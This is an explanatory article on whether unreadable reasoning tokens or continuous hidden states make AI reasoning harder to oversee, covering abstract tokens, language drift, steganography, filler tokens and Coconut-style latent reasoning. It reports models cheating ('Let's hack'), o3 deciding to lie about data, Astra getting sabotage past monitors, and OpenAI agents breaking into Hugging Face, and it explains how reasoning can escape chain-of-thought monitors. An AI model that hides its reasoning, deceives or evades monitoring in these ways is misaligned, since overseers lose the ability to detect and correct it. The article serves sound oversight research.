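# Unreadable tokens and continuous hidden states: which kind of opaque AI reasoning is easier to oversee

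## Tokens, hidden states and what an overseer does with them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question immediately, but on hard problems it does much better if it first produces some intermediate reasoning. This reasoning is usually ordinary writing, but researchers have also trained models that reason in symbols nobody can read, and others that reason in long lists of numbers that never become symbols. Both kinds need far fewer steps than models that reason in written English, which makes them cheaper to run. But people who supervise AI systems have come to rely on reading the reasoning to see how a model reached its answer, and with these models they can't.

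An overseer is the developer, auditor or automated system that checks a model's behaviour. It may want to record the model's reasoning, search its internal states for particular signs, raise an alarm, or change a reasoning step to see what happens. How the model computes determines whether unreadable tokens or continuous hidden states make these tasks harder.

### From a question to an answer

Models work on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 words, word fragments, numbers and punctuation marks. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) illustrates its models' output with a school problem that this section also uses: if John writes 20 pages a day, how long will he need to write three books of 400 pages each?

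Software splits the question into tokens, and the model looks up an embedding for each one, which is a vector (a list of numbers) learned during training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, every layer takes in a vector and computes a new one, called a hidden state. Part of each layer, called attention, lets the computation at one position use the hidden states of earlier positions. The rest of the layer works on each position separately.

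After the final layer, the model turns the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the text and runs the longer text through all the layers again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. A model trained to show its working writes 3\*400=1200, then 1200/20=60, and then gives the answer, 60. The tokens between the question and the answer are the chain of thought, and the model reads them as it generates each new token.

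This working improves accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues trained copies of one small model, with about a billion parameters, in different ways. The version that wrote out the equations solved 61.9% of a standard set of such problems, compared with 25.5% for the version that answered directly.

### The only way back down

Why should writing things down help a machine that has already computed them? Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, set out the reason in two lines. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_i^0$ for the embedding and $L$ for the last layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information moves between positions by two routes:

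$$\text{attention:}\quad h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1} \quad (i \le j)$$

$$\text{token feedback:}\quad h_i^{L} \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0}$$

Here $p_i$ is the list of probabilities over the vocabulary and $x_{i+1}$ is the token that the model samples from it. Attention carries hidden states from earlier positions to later ones, always into the next layer up. Only the sampled token gets from the top layer back to the bottom. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17, bits of information, while a hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers.

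In John's case, suppose the model works out 1200 somewhere in its upper layers. The lower layers at later positions cannot use that result, because they have access only to the lower-layer states of earlier positions, which don't yet contain 1200. The model may still be able to divide 1200 by 20 in the same pass if enough layers remain above. Otherwise, it has to write 1200, which then enters the first layer as an embedding, so the full stack of layers is available for the division.

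A large model can easily do two steps of arithmetic, but the limit matters when a task takes many steps. Tirosh and colleagues trained tiny two-layer transformers to track five objects through a series of rearrangements and report their final positions in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps. The standard version handled six rearrangements but did no better than chance at twelve or more, even after eight times the normal training. A version of the same depth that also fed its output probabilities back to the bottom layer at every position solved every length up to sixteen, the longest used in its training.

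Engineers have long seen this as a defect. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the fact that a layer cannot use the higher-level results already computed for earlier text, and introduces a transformer whose layers can. The same limitation helps an overseer, because it forces long reasoning through a narrow channel that someone can monitor.

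Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person at a whiteboard who forgets everything every ten seconds and may add one word each time. The comparison holds even though real systems keep earlier hidden states in a cache, because the cache only saves time, and the model could recompute its contents from the tokens. In a standard transformer, the tokens and the weights (the numbers fixed by training) therefore determine all the hidden states.

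Some of the newest models may no longer be standard transformers. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a press report that OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with recurrent depth, meaning that the model runs some of its layers several times before it emits a token. Late results can then reach earlier layers with no token in between. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. If so, Astra can do more computation between tokens than a standard transformer, but long chains of reasoning still have to pass through tokens.

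### One problem, four kinds of reasoning

John's problem could look like this in each of the forms that matter here.

| Kind of reasoning | What stands between question and answer |
|---|---|
| Readable text | 3\*400=1200, 1200/20=60 |
| Pause tokens | pause pause pause pause pause pause |
| Abstract tokens | C AE F A BB D |
| Continuous thoughts | (0.42, −1.07, …) (−0.33, 0.90, …) and four more vectors |

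The last three rows are illustrations, and the vectors in the table are invented. Pause tokens, which *Think before you speak* (2023) introduced, are copies of one filler symbol that give the model extra positions to compute at. Abstract tokens come from a reserved vocabulary with no meaning before training. The letters in the table are from an example about a car journey in *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026). A continuous thought is a last-layer hidden state that goes straight back into the model as its next input. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes this process in two models that each take six such steps.

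Abstract tokens, like ordinary ones, pass only a few bits from each step to the next, but nobody can read what they carry. Continuous thoughts remove that limit. A pause token is always the same symbol, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer, and whatever the model gains from the extra positions stays in its hidden states.

### Why people began to read the reasoning

Chains of thought became common because they made models better at hard tasks, and their use for oversight was a side benefit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by people from several rival AI companies, universities and government, turned that use into a research programme. It proposes automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that somebody can block the action or look more closely.

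Their main argument rests on the transformer architecture. Severe harms such as a sophisticated cyberattack probably take a lot of planning, long planning in a transformer has to pass through the tokens, and models learn from human writing to use tokens roughly as people do, so some of the planning should be readable. Their weaker argument is that models often think out loud even when they don't need to. Training also typically rewards only the final answer, so the chain of thought may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. For example, models caught cheating had written things like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought.

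The argument from necessity shows that something must pass through the tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can read it. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle give the tokens meanings that nobody can decode, and abstract tokens do this deliberately. Continuous thoughts undermine even the claim that something must pass through the tokens, because long planning then doesn't need them.

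Even ordinary written reasoning is incomplete, and sometimes it misleads. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways this happens. A model may settle on an answer before it writes anything and then write the reasoning as a justification. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words have little to do with what it computes. Or it may hide information in its choice and order of words, which is called steganography. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak thinks critics overstate the problem because they test models on tasks too easy to need a chain of thought, where the text can have no role in reaching the answer. That seems right, but it is reassuring only for hard tasks, and models can do a growing set of tasks without writing out their reasoning.

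According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it can sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no sign of steganography. OpenAI still monitors the chains of thought, and it has a practical reason to do so. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its chain-of-thought monitoring would likely have caught the agents if it had been running.

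### Four things an overseer does

Logging means storing the reasoning so that someone can search it, compare it or replay it later. Logging text requires saving only the output, so John's log would be two short equations. Continuous thoughts don't appear in the output, so someone has to save the activations (the hidden states and other internal values) while the model runs. Replaying either kind of reasoning also requires the model's weights.

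Overseers' access varies widely. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks it in four tiers, from most to least direct: the activations, the raw reasoning, the provider's summary of that reasoning, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step down can lose information. For example, a summary may drop hedging and backtracking that would be useful to a monitor.

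Probing means training a small classifier on hidden states to detect what they encode. An overseer needs activations to do this, and therefore needs the weights or the cooperation of someone who has them. Li and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model 200 tasks about security flaws in code, recorded its hidden states while it reread its own reasoning, and trained probes to tell whether that reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. A good probe score shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

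An overseer can test whether the model relies on a reasoning step by intervening, which means changing, removing or replacing the step and observing or correcting the result. With text, this can be very simple if the overseer has a way to run the model from an edited chain. The overseer could change 1200 to 1300 in John's chain, let the model continue, and see whether it now answers 65. An answer of 60 would suggest that the model either corrected the slip or never relied on the written number. Editing a hidden state requires access to the weights and control over the activations during the run. Li and colleagues flattened the direction in the hidden states that their vulnerability probe had picked out. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, but this evidence is only suggestive.

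Monitoring means judging from the available traces whether a given behaviour is taking place. A monitor may use stored text, hidden states, or hidden states that a tool has translated into words, and the access it needs depends on which of these it uses. A monitor with good access can still judge poorly. In the same study, a jury of language models received the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer, and had to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have matched it 53% of the time.

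### Discrete, readable, faithful

Arguments about opaque reasoning often run these three words together.

A step is discrete if it comes from a fixed, finite list. The token 1200 and the abstract token AE are both discrete. An overseer can copy such a step exactly, count how often it occurs and check whether two of them are the same. A computer also stores a continuous thought with finite precision, but the overseer has no vocabulary to look it up in, and two vectors that differ slightly may or may not have the same effect.

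A step is readable if a person can tell its role from the step itself. AE is discrete but fails this test. People can also recover some content from continuous states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave a model that reasons in continuous thoughts a problem about the time someone spent on puzzles, whose solution runs 10×3=30, 5×8=40, 30+40=70. When they compared the model's hidden states with the vocabulary, the closest matches at three of the positions were 30, 40 and 70. Readable reasoning can also be incomplete, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility (whether a person can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains everything needed to reach the answer).

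Faithful reasoning reflects the computation that actually produces the answer. Li and colleagues call a reasoning step faithful only if the hidden states encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. Discrete, readable text can still be unfaithful. Levy and colleagues imagine a process that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back. On John's problem it would write 1210, then 70, and answer 60. A reader would see bad arithmetic even though the underlying computation was correct.

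A continuous thought can't be unfaithful in quite this way, because it is part of the model's computation rather than a report on it. But translating the vector into words can introduce errors, even though the vector itself is exactly what the model used.

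## Reasoning in tokens that nobody can read

Opaque tokens come about in two ways. Some developers invent symbols with no prior meaning and train a model to reason in them. Other models start out reasoning in ordinary words, but training that rewards only correct answers gradually changes how they use those words.

### Training a model to reason in 64 symbols

In April 2026, Ramji and colleagues at IBM introduced abstract tokens that are unreadable by design. They took models that could already follow instructions and added 64 tokens to the vocabulary, labelled A to Z, then AA, AB and so on, plus a pair of markers that open and close the reasoning. The model can write at most 128 of these tokens before it has to answer in ordinary language.

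Every new token starts with a random embedding, so at first it means nothing to the model either. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well, did not fix this on its own. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, before any of this training and 82.0% after reinforcement learning alone. The researchers therefore began with a warm-up that used worked solutions in English.

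Each warm-up example contains, in order, a question, the English reasoning, a row of abstract tokens and the answer. An attention mask lets the abstract tokens draw on the question and the English reasoning, but lets the answer draw only on the question and the abstract tokens. On John's problem, the model has to learn to answer 60 while the mask hides the equations 3\*400=1200 and 1200/20=60 from the answer, so any useful information in them has to reach the answer through the positions of the abstract tokens.

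An inequality makes this precise. Let $X$ be the question, $R$ the English reasoning, $Z$ the abstract tokens, $H$ the hidden states at their positions and $Y$ the answer:

$$I(R;Y \mid X,Z) \le I(R;H \mid X,Z)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Once the question and the tokens are fixed, the answer can depend on the English reasoning only as much as the hidden states do. So the mask encourages the model to put information about that reasoning in the hidden states at the abstract positions, but not necessarily in the choice of tokens. In the first round, the choice of tokens can't carry any of this information because the researchers pick them at random. For each step of the English reasoning, they draw between one token and half as many tokens as the step contains. From the second round on, the model picks the abstract tokens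 itself while it can see the English.

In actual use the model won't have any English reasoning to work from, so the second half of each round removes it. The model writes abstract tokens from the question alone, and the researchers then train it on the question, those tokens and the correct answer. This is called self-distillation, because the model learns from its own output. The warm-up has three such rounds.

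Constrained decoding keeps the model from slipping back into English while it reasons:

$$\pi_{\text{abs}}(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\sum_{u \in A} \pi(u \mid h)} \quad \text{for } a \in A$$

Here $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability the model gives token $a$ after the text $h$, and $A$ contains the 64 abstract tokens and the closing marker. The software discards all other tokens and scales up the remaining probabilities. If the model gave 2% to C, 1% to F and nothing to the rest of $A$, these would become 67% and 33%.

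The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, each consisting of an abstract trace and an ordinary answer. A second language model scores the answers from 0 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. Training then makes attempts that score above the average for their question more likely, including their abstract tokens. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the warmed-up model. The scoring instructions cover only the answer, so nothing at this stage rewards a trace for being one that people could follow.

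### What the tokens save and what a reader loses

For comparison, the researchers also trained the eight-billion-parameter model to reason in English, again with reinforcement learning.

| Test | English reasoning: score (tokens) | Abstract tokens: score (tokens) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition problems | 92.6 (1,671) | 90.8 (144) | 11.6 times |
| AlpacaEval, general instructions | 58.4 (496) | 60.8 (225) | 2.2 times |
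| HotpotQA, questions that combine facts | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) | 4.3 times |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 51.5 (1,382) | 50.5 (174) | 7.9 times |
| AIME 2025, harder competition problems | 25.6 (9,343) | 24.4 (3,438) | 2.7 times |

The scores are close throughout, and a 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results. But the token counts cover both the reasoning and the answer. The abstract trace can't exceed 128 tokens, so more than 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens on AIME, the hardest test, must be ordinary text that comes after it. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so nearly all of that text is presumably working steps, and the model still seems to do most of its reasoning on this test in readable text.

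That working can disappear completely on easier problems. In one published example, the task is to count the five-digit numbers that are divisible by 5 and have digits that add up to 20. The English reasoning shows 597 that end in 0 and 519 that end in 5. The abstract trace begins R C M BA Q AD AD and is followed by the correct answer, 1116, with no explanation, so a reader cannot check how the model got there.

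In another, more worrying example, the task is to find the altitude of a triangle from corner A to side b, which makes no sense under the usual labelling because A lies on side b. The English reasoning identifies the contradiction and then treats b as the opposite side. The model with abstract tokens also gives 12, but its answer makes the same substitution without mentioning it, so the answer looks fine and the reader never learns that the question had a mistake.

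### Codes that stand for stretches of text

Unreadable tokens can keep a much closer link to language. In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made theirs by compressing English reasoning. An encoder turns each stretch of 16 text tokens into a vector. The system then finds the nearest vector in a codebook of 1,024 and uses that entry's number as the new token. A decoder learns to reconstruct the original 16 tokens from the new token and the question.

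They then trained language models on solutions that begin in codes and continue in English. The length of the coded part varied at random from zero to 16 codes, with 16 codes standing for 256 text tokens. Averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 37.9%, compared with 33.4% for one trained on English alone. Its responses were only slightly shorter, at about 514 tokens compared with 579. When the researchers replaced all the English with codes, the score fell to 15.0%, so on these problems the method needed a good deal of readable text to work.

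Su and colleagues acknowledge that opaque tokens may raise safety concerns, and answer that their decoder can turn the codes back into text. This helps only partly, because a code chosen from 1,024 can carry at most 10 bits, far less than 16 tokens of text can hold. The decoder has to infer the rest from the question and from what such text usually looks like. John's two equations would be compressed into one or two codes. If the model had multiplied wrongly, the decoder might still use the 3 and 400 in the question to write the correct answer, 1200.

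The link between a code and its decoded text also depends on how training continues. Su and colleagues' models learn by imitating codes that came from real text, so little in their training pushes them to use the codes differently. If a developer then rewarded only correct answers, a code could take on a new role while the decoder still produced its old text. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a similar design, which compresses pictures of written reasoning into discrete codes and keeps a text-recognition decoder just for reading them, and the same problem could arise there.

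### Words that lose their meaning

Reasoning in ordinary words can become opaque too. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) distinguishes three forms of this. In linguistic drift, the only form that produces strange-looking tokens, a model develops its own way of writing, which looks to an outsider like an unknown language or dialect. In steganography, a model hides a message in text that reads normally. In alien reasoning, a model uses concepts that people don't have, so reading it is like reading an advanced mathematical proof without the training.

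*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), the best-known study of strange-looking reasoning, turned out to be partly wrong. Jose tested 14 models and used GPT-4o to grade how hard their reasoning was to read. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then answered in clear prose. Anthropic's Claude models were easier to read. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and, among models trained in the same way, in larger models. Accuracy fell by 53% when Jose cut the reasoning off once it became illegible.

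The blogger nostalgebraist then repeated the R1 test on a different company's servers, using 100 graduate-level science questions with three attempts at each. Higher scores meant less legible text. According to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the average score dropped from 4.3 to 2.3. No chain of thought scored above 5, whereas 29% had scored above 7 in the original study. The model also got more answers right. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the new run.

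Jose accepted that badly configured servers had contaminated the results and that the evidence didn't support some of the paper's claims. Jose also pointed out that garbled reasoning might still be better than none. The 53% drop doesn't show this, because cutting off the reasoning also removes any sensible text that would have followed. The repeat covered only R1, so we don't know how much of the result for the other models is real. Anyone who finds gibberish in a log should check the software before concluding that the model has invented a language.

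The evidence for drift in OpenAI's o3 is better. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* describes reasoning that OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research published in September 2025, in which o3 decides to lie about scientific data amid phrases like "synergy customizing illusions". A reader commenting on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites that study's finding that o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in web text. The odd words were more common in answers to science questions than in tests for scheming. One of the study's authors adds that words had already shifted in meaning before safety training, but that o3's repeated strings of words appeared almost entirely after it.

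The commenters disagree about whether reinforcement learning normally causes this. Some argue that o3 may just reflect a messy training process, because models from many other companies write much more ordinary English, some of them probably after more reinforcement learning than o3. Others reply that those companies may have trained their models' reasoning to look readable. Both could be right, and outsiders can't tell without knowing how the companies trained their models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) supports a narrower claim, that the drift in leading models came from reinforcement learning on novel reasoning tasks. It focuses on new, internally coherent ways of writing, which an outsider might be able to learn.

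According to a system card quoted in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for the earlier GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, so a reader with a dictionary could follow them. They appeared more often when the model got stuck in repetitive loops.

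Reasoning written in ordinary words can still be hard to follow if it is so concise that it leaves out steps a weaker reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models could use a stronger model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models, gave two small models longer and longer opening portions of each, and averaged the small models' accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but came eleventh on this measure. More accurate models tended to do somewhat worse on it, although Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were also among the most accurate, came first and third.

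Steganography is harder to measure because the text looks normal. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reported that models have trouble deliberately shaping their own reasoning, so they would presumably also struggle to hide messages in it. This may change as training methods and models develop. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their reasoning. It predicts that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

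### A message or a place to compute

When a model writes AE rather than F, the choice may encode information that the model uses later, or the model might just need somewhere to compute, as it does with pause tokens. If the tokens encode information, someone could in principle learn to read them, but otherwise a log of the tokens contains nothing to decode.

The best evidence that the tokens carry messages comes from changing the size of the vocabulary. Ramji and colleagues repeated their training with anywhere from 1 to 512 abstract tokens. With only one token, traces can differ only in length. Scores rose as the vocabulary grew, then levelled off or fell slightly, and 64 tokens worked best overall. Shuffling the tokens also lowers accuracy. But this doesn't prove that the tokens carry information about the particular problem. Different tokens have different embeddings, which could make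 the model do different computations at different positions. The model might benefit from that even if it wrote nearly the same sequence of tokens for every question.

They also counted how often the model used each token. After reinforcement learning, F was far more common than any other, and the rest roughly followed a power law, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of rank:

$$f(r) \propto r^{-\alpha}$$

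Here $r$ is a token's rank and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the frequencies fall. Words in natural languages follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law, and Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned meaningful concepts and reuses them. That inference is weak, because someone who hits keys at random, including the space bar, also produces "words" whose frequencies roughly follow a power law. Heavy use of one token also limits how much information the trace can carry. If all 64 tokens were equally common, each would carry 6 bits, or 768 bits over a full trace, but a token that is easy to predict carries very little.

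Better evidence would come from problems that share an intermediate result. For example, 1200 could be a number of pages in one problem, dollars in another and kilometres in a third, and researchers could check whether the traces have anything in common. If someone could recover the number from the tokens without seeing the question, that would show that the tokens contain it, though not that the model uses it.

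A task that the model can't do in a single pass would be more decisive. One candidate is tracking five objects through twelve or more rearrangements, which Tirosh and colleagues' standard two-layer transformer failed at. Pause tokens shouldn't help much, because they can't carry a result back to the first layer. If a model of the same depth succeeded with abstract tokens but failed with the same number of pause tokens after equally thorough training, the abstract tokens would almost certainly be passing on intermediate arrangements. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so two abstract tokens could identify any of them, and a researcher could try to work out the code.

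Abstract tokens probably both carry information and give the model positions at which to compute. The warm-up teaches the model to use the hidden states at those positions, and reinforcement learning then favours whichever sequences lead to good answers. Drifted words may sometimes serve neither purpose. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* notes that models can learn useless reasoning patterns, and a phrase that happened to accompany correct answers could survive training this way.

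### Where a reader can start

Drifted words are the easiest to interpret because a reader can start from their old meanings and the ordinary English around them. With Token Assorted, a reader can start from the text that each code compresses, although the decoder may add details that the model never used. Steganography is harder to interpret than either because the words' ordinary meanings mislead the reader. In alien reasoning, the reader may know the words, but that isn't enough to understand the concepts.

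Abstract tokens give overseers very little evidence of how a model reasons. The warm-up produces pairs of English reasoning and abstract tokens, which someone with the training data could line up like a text and its translation. But the later training drops the English, and Ramji and colleagues hope that the model will find ways of reasoning that its teacher didn't use. If it does, the old pairs become an unreliable guide to what the tokens mean. Overseers could still count how often each token appears, but these frequencies are of limited use because abstract tokens have no known language underneath. Codebreakers need to know the underlying language when they use letter frequencies to crack a simple cipher.

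Pause tokens don't leave even that much, so anything there is to find is in the hidden states.

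## Reasoning in hidden states: pause tokens, continuous thoughts and looped layers

Pause tokens are one way to move reasoning into hidden states. Other designs feed a hidden state back in as the next input instead of a token, or run the same layers several times before the model writes anything. All of these designs give the model more computation before it answers. Whether that computation runs in parallel or in sequence matters for oversight, because a model normally has to write down intermediate results when its reasoning takes a long chain of dependent steps.

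### More positions, no more depth

Appending ten pause tokens to a question lets a model compute ten more hidden states per layer before it answers. In *Think before you speak*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Google trained a one-billion-parameter model with pause tokens. During initial training, they scattered copies of the token through the text, at about a tenth of the positions, and did not train the model to predict them. When they later trained it for a particular task, they put 10 or 50 copies after each question and ignored the model's output until the last copy.

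This model beat an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 points, on questions about a given passage. On GSM8k, a standard set of school math problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Results were weaker and more mixed when the researchers added the pause tokens only in the second stage of training, so a model of this size seems to have to learn early how to use them.

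A blank position can help if a problem splits into many small, independent pieces. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) used a task of this kind, in which the model sees a list of short strings of digits and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1+7+2 and 0+3+7 both end in 0. If a row of dots follows the list, the model can use each dot to add one pair of strings in one layer and look in the next layer for a third string that brings the sum to zero. The final position then checks whether any dot found a match. On lists of 12 strings, a four-layer model with 34 million parameters was always right with dots, but only 66% of the time without them, which is close to guessing.

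The computation at each of these dots doesn't depend on the result at any other. But in John's problem from the first section, the model needs to get 1200 before it can divide by 20. However many pause tokens it has, it still has to do both steps in one pass through the layers.

Pfau and colleagues make the limit precise with a result from complexity theory. A transformer that answers in one pass on an input of length $n$ is no more powerful than a circuit whose depth stays fixed as $n$ grows and whose size is a polynomial in $n$. Problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Suppose someone adds a polynomial number of dots. The circuit then has

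$$\text{depth } O(1), \qquad \text{size } \mathrm{poly}(\mathrm{poly}(n)) = \mathrm{poly}(n)$$

so it gets wider but no deeper, and the model stays within TC⁰. Tracking objects through a long series of rearrangements, as Tirosh and colleagues' small models had to do, is believed to lie outside this class. A chain of thought can get past the limit because every written token goes back to the first layer.

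Even where dots could help, models were hard to train to use them. Pfau and colleagues had to include written solutions in the training data that listed the sums of pairs independently. A model trained on dots alone did no better than one without dots, and solutions in which each step depended on the last generally didn't help either. Most human reasoning has such dependent steps, which might explain why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler.

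### Filler in recent models

Later models gained the ability without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer fairly easy competition math problems immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 before the answer. Nonsense Latin and repeating the problem each worked as well as the numbers. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3.

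Greenblatt then tried questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), filler raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 46% to 60% on questions with two links and from 18% to 34% on those with three. No model did much better than chance on questions with four. Part of the difficulty is recalling the facts, so this result doesn't by itself show a limit on serial depth. When the prompt listed the possible facts for each link, and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 got more than 75% of the four-link questions right.

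The benefit depends heavily on the model and the task. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick improved only on multiplication, and GLM-5 on neither. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on nested arithmetic without filler, so this test can't show whether filler helps a model that strong.

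*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports the largest gains. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. In DeepSeek V3 with no filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with early values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots as filler, the values kept this order across layers but spread out across the dots. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to work like a single forward pass with more room, as the theory predicts.

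A model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5 some examples and told it not to reason in words. It complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, counting to 25 raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%, though anyone reading the output would see only the counting.

Some of the benefit of filler tokens may not come from work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, and the model's multiplication still improved. The extra tokens may simply have changed how the model distributed its attention. The gains on their tasks were also small compared with those from written reasoning.

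But filler can serve a purpose that the output doesn't reveal. The same researchers told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. When the product was odd, the model followed this rule 33.5% of the time without filler and 44.5% of the time with it, and filler didn't make it worse at multiplying. Filler made no significant difference with two more complicated rules, so the ability looks limited for now.

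### Feeding a hidden state back in

Continuous thoughts give a model the serial steps that pause tokens can't. The best-known method is Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, developed at Meta. Let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the embeddings of the question, including a marker that opens the reasoning. Let $F$ stand for running all the layers and taking the last-layer hidden state at the final position. The continuous thoughts $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are then

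$$z_1 = F(e_1,\dots,e_n), \qquad z_{k+1} = F(e_1,\dots,e_n,z_1,\dots,z_k)$$

After a fixed number of thoughts, a second marker switches the model back to ordinary text. In John's problem, $z_1$ could carry 1200 from the top layer to the bottom, and the next pass could divide it by 20.

With $L$ layers and $K$ pause tokens, the longest chain of computation between the question and the first token of the answer is $L$ layers. With $K$ continuous thoughts it is $(K+1)L$, because each thought has to pass through every layer before the next can start. For six thoughts in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the chain is 84 layers long instead of 12. The reasoning is in the vectors $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and the hidden states that the model computes between them. The method never converts these vectors into probabilities for words, although this is possible.

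Models struggle to learn this from questions and answers alone. When Hao and colleagues tried it with GPT-2, it solved 14.4% of the GSM8k problems, compared with 16.5% for a version that answered directly. They had more success when they started from written solutions and removed the text in stages, putting two thoughts in place of each step. For John's problem, the stages would be:

| Stage | What the model trains on, after the question |
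|---|---|
| Start | 3\*400=1200, 1200/20=60, answer |
| First | two thoughts, 1200/20=60, answer |
| Second | four thoughts, answer |

On GSM8k, training had three such stages and then a last one that removed any reasoning text still left, so the final model always used six thoughts. At every stage, training scored the model only on the text that remained. The first two thoughts therefore only had to help the model predict what came next. If a person can find 3\*400=1200 in them, it is a by-product, because training didn't require them to encode it.

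*CODI* (2025) describes another approach, in which one model learns two tasks at once. As the teacher, it writes out its reasoning, and as the student, it uses continuous thoughts. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three errors:

$$\text{total error} = w_1\,\varepsilon_{\text{written}} + w_2\,\varepsilon_{\text{thoughts}} + w_3\,\varepsilon_{\text{match}}$$

The developer chooses the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. The first two errors measure how well the model does each task. The third compares the hidden states of student and teacher at one key token and pulls the student's towards the teacher's. The thoughts therefore have to lead to much the same internal state as the written equations would, but the student can reach that state through any intermediate steps.

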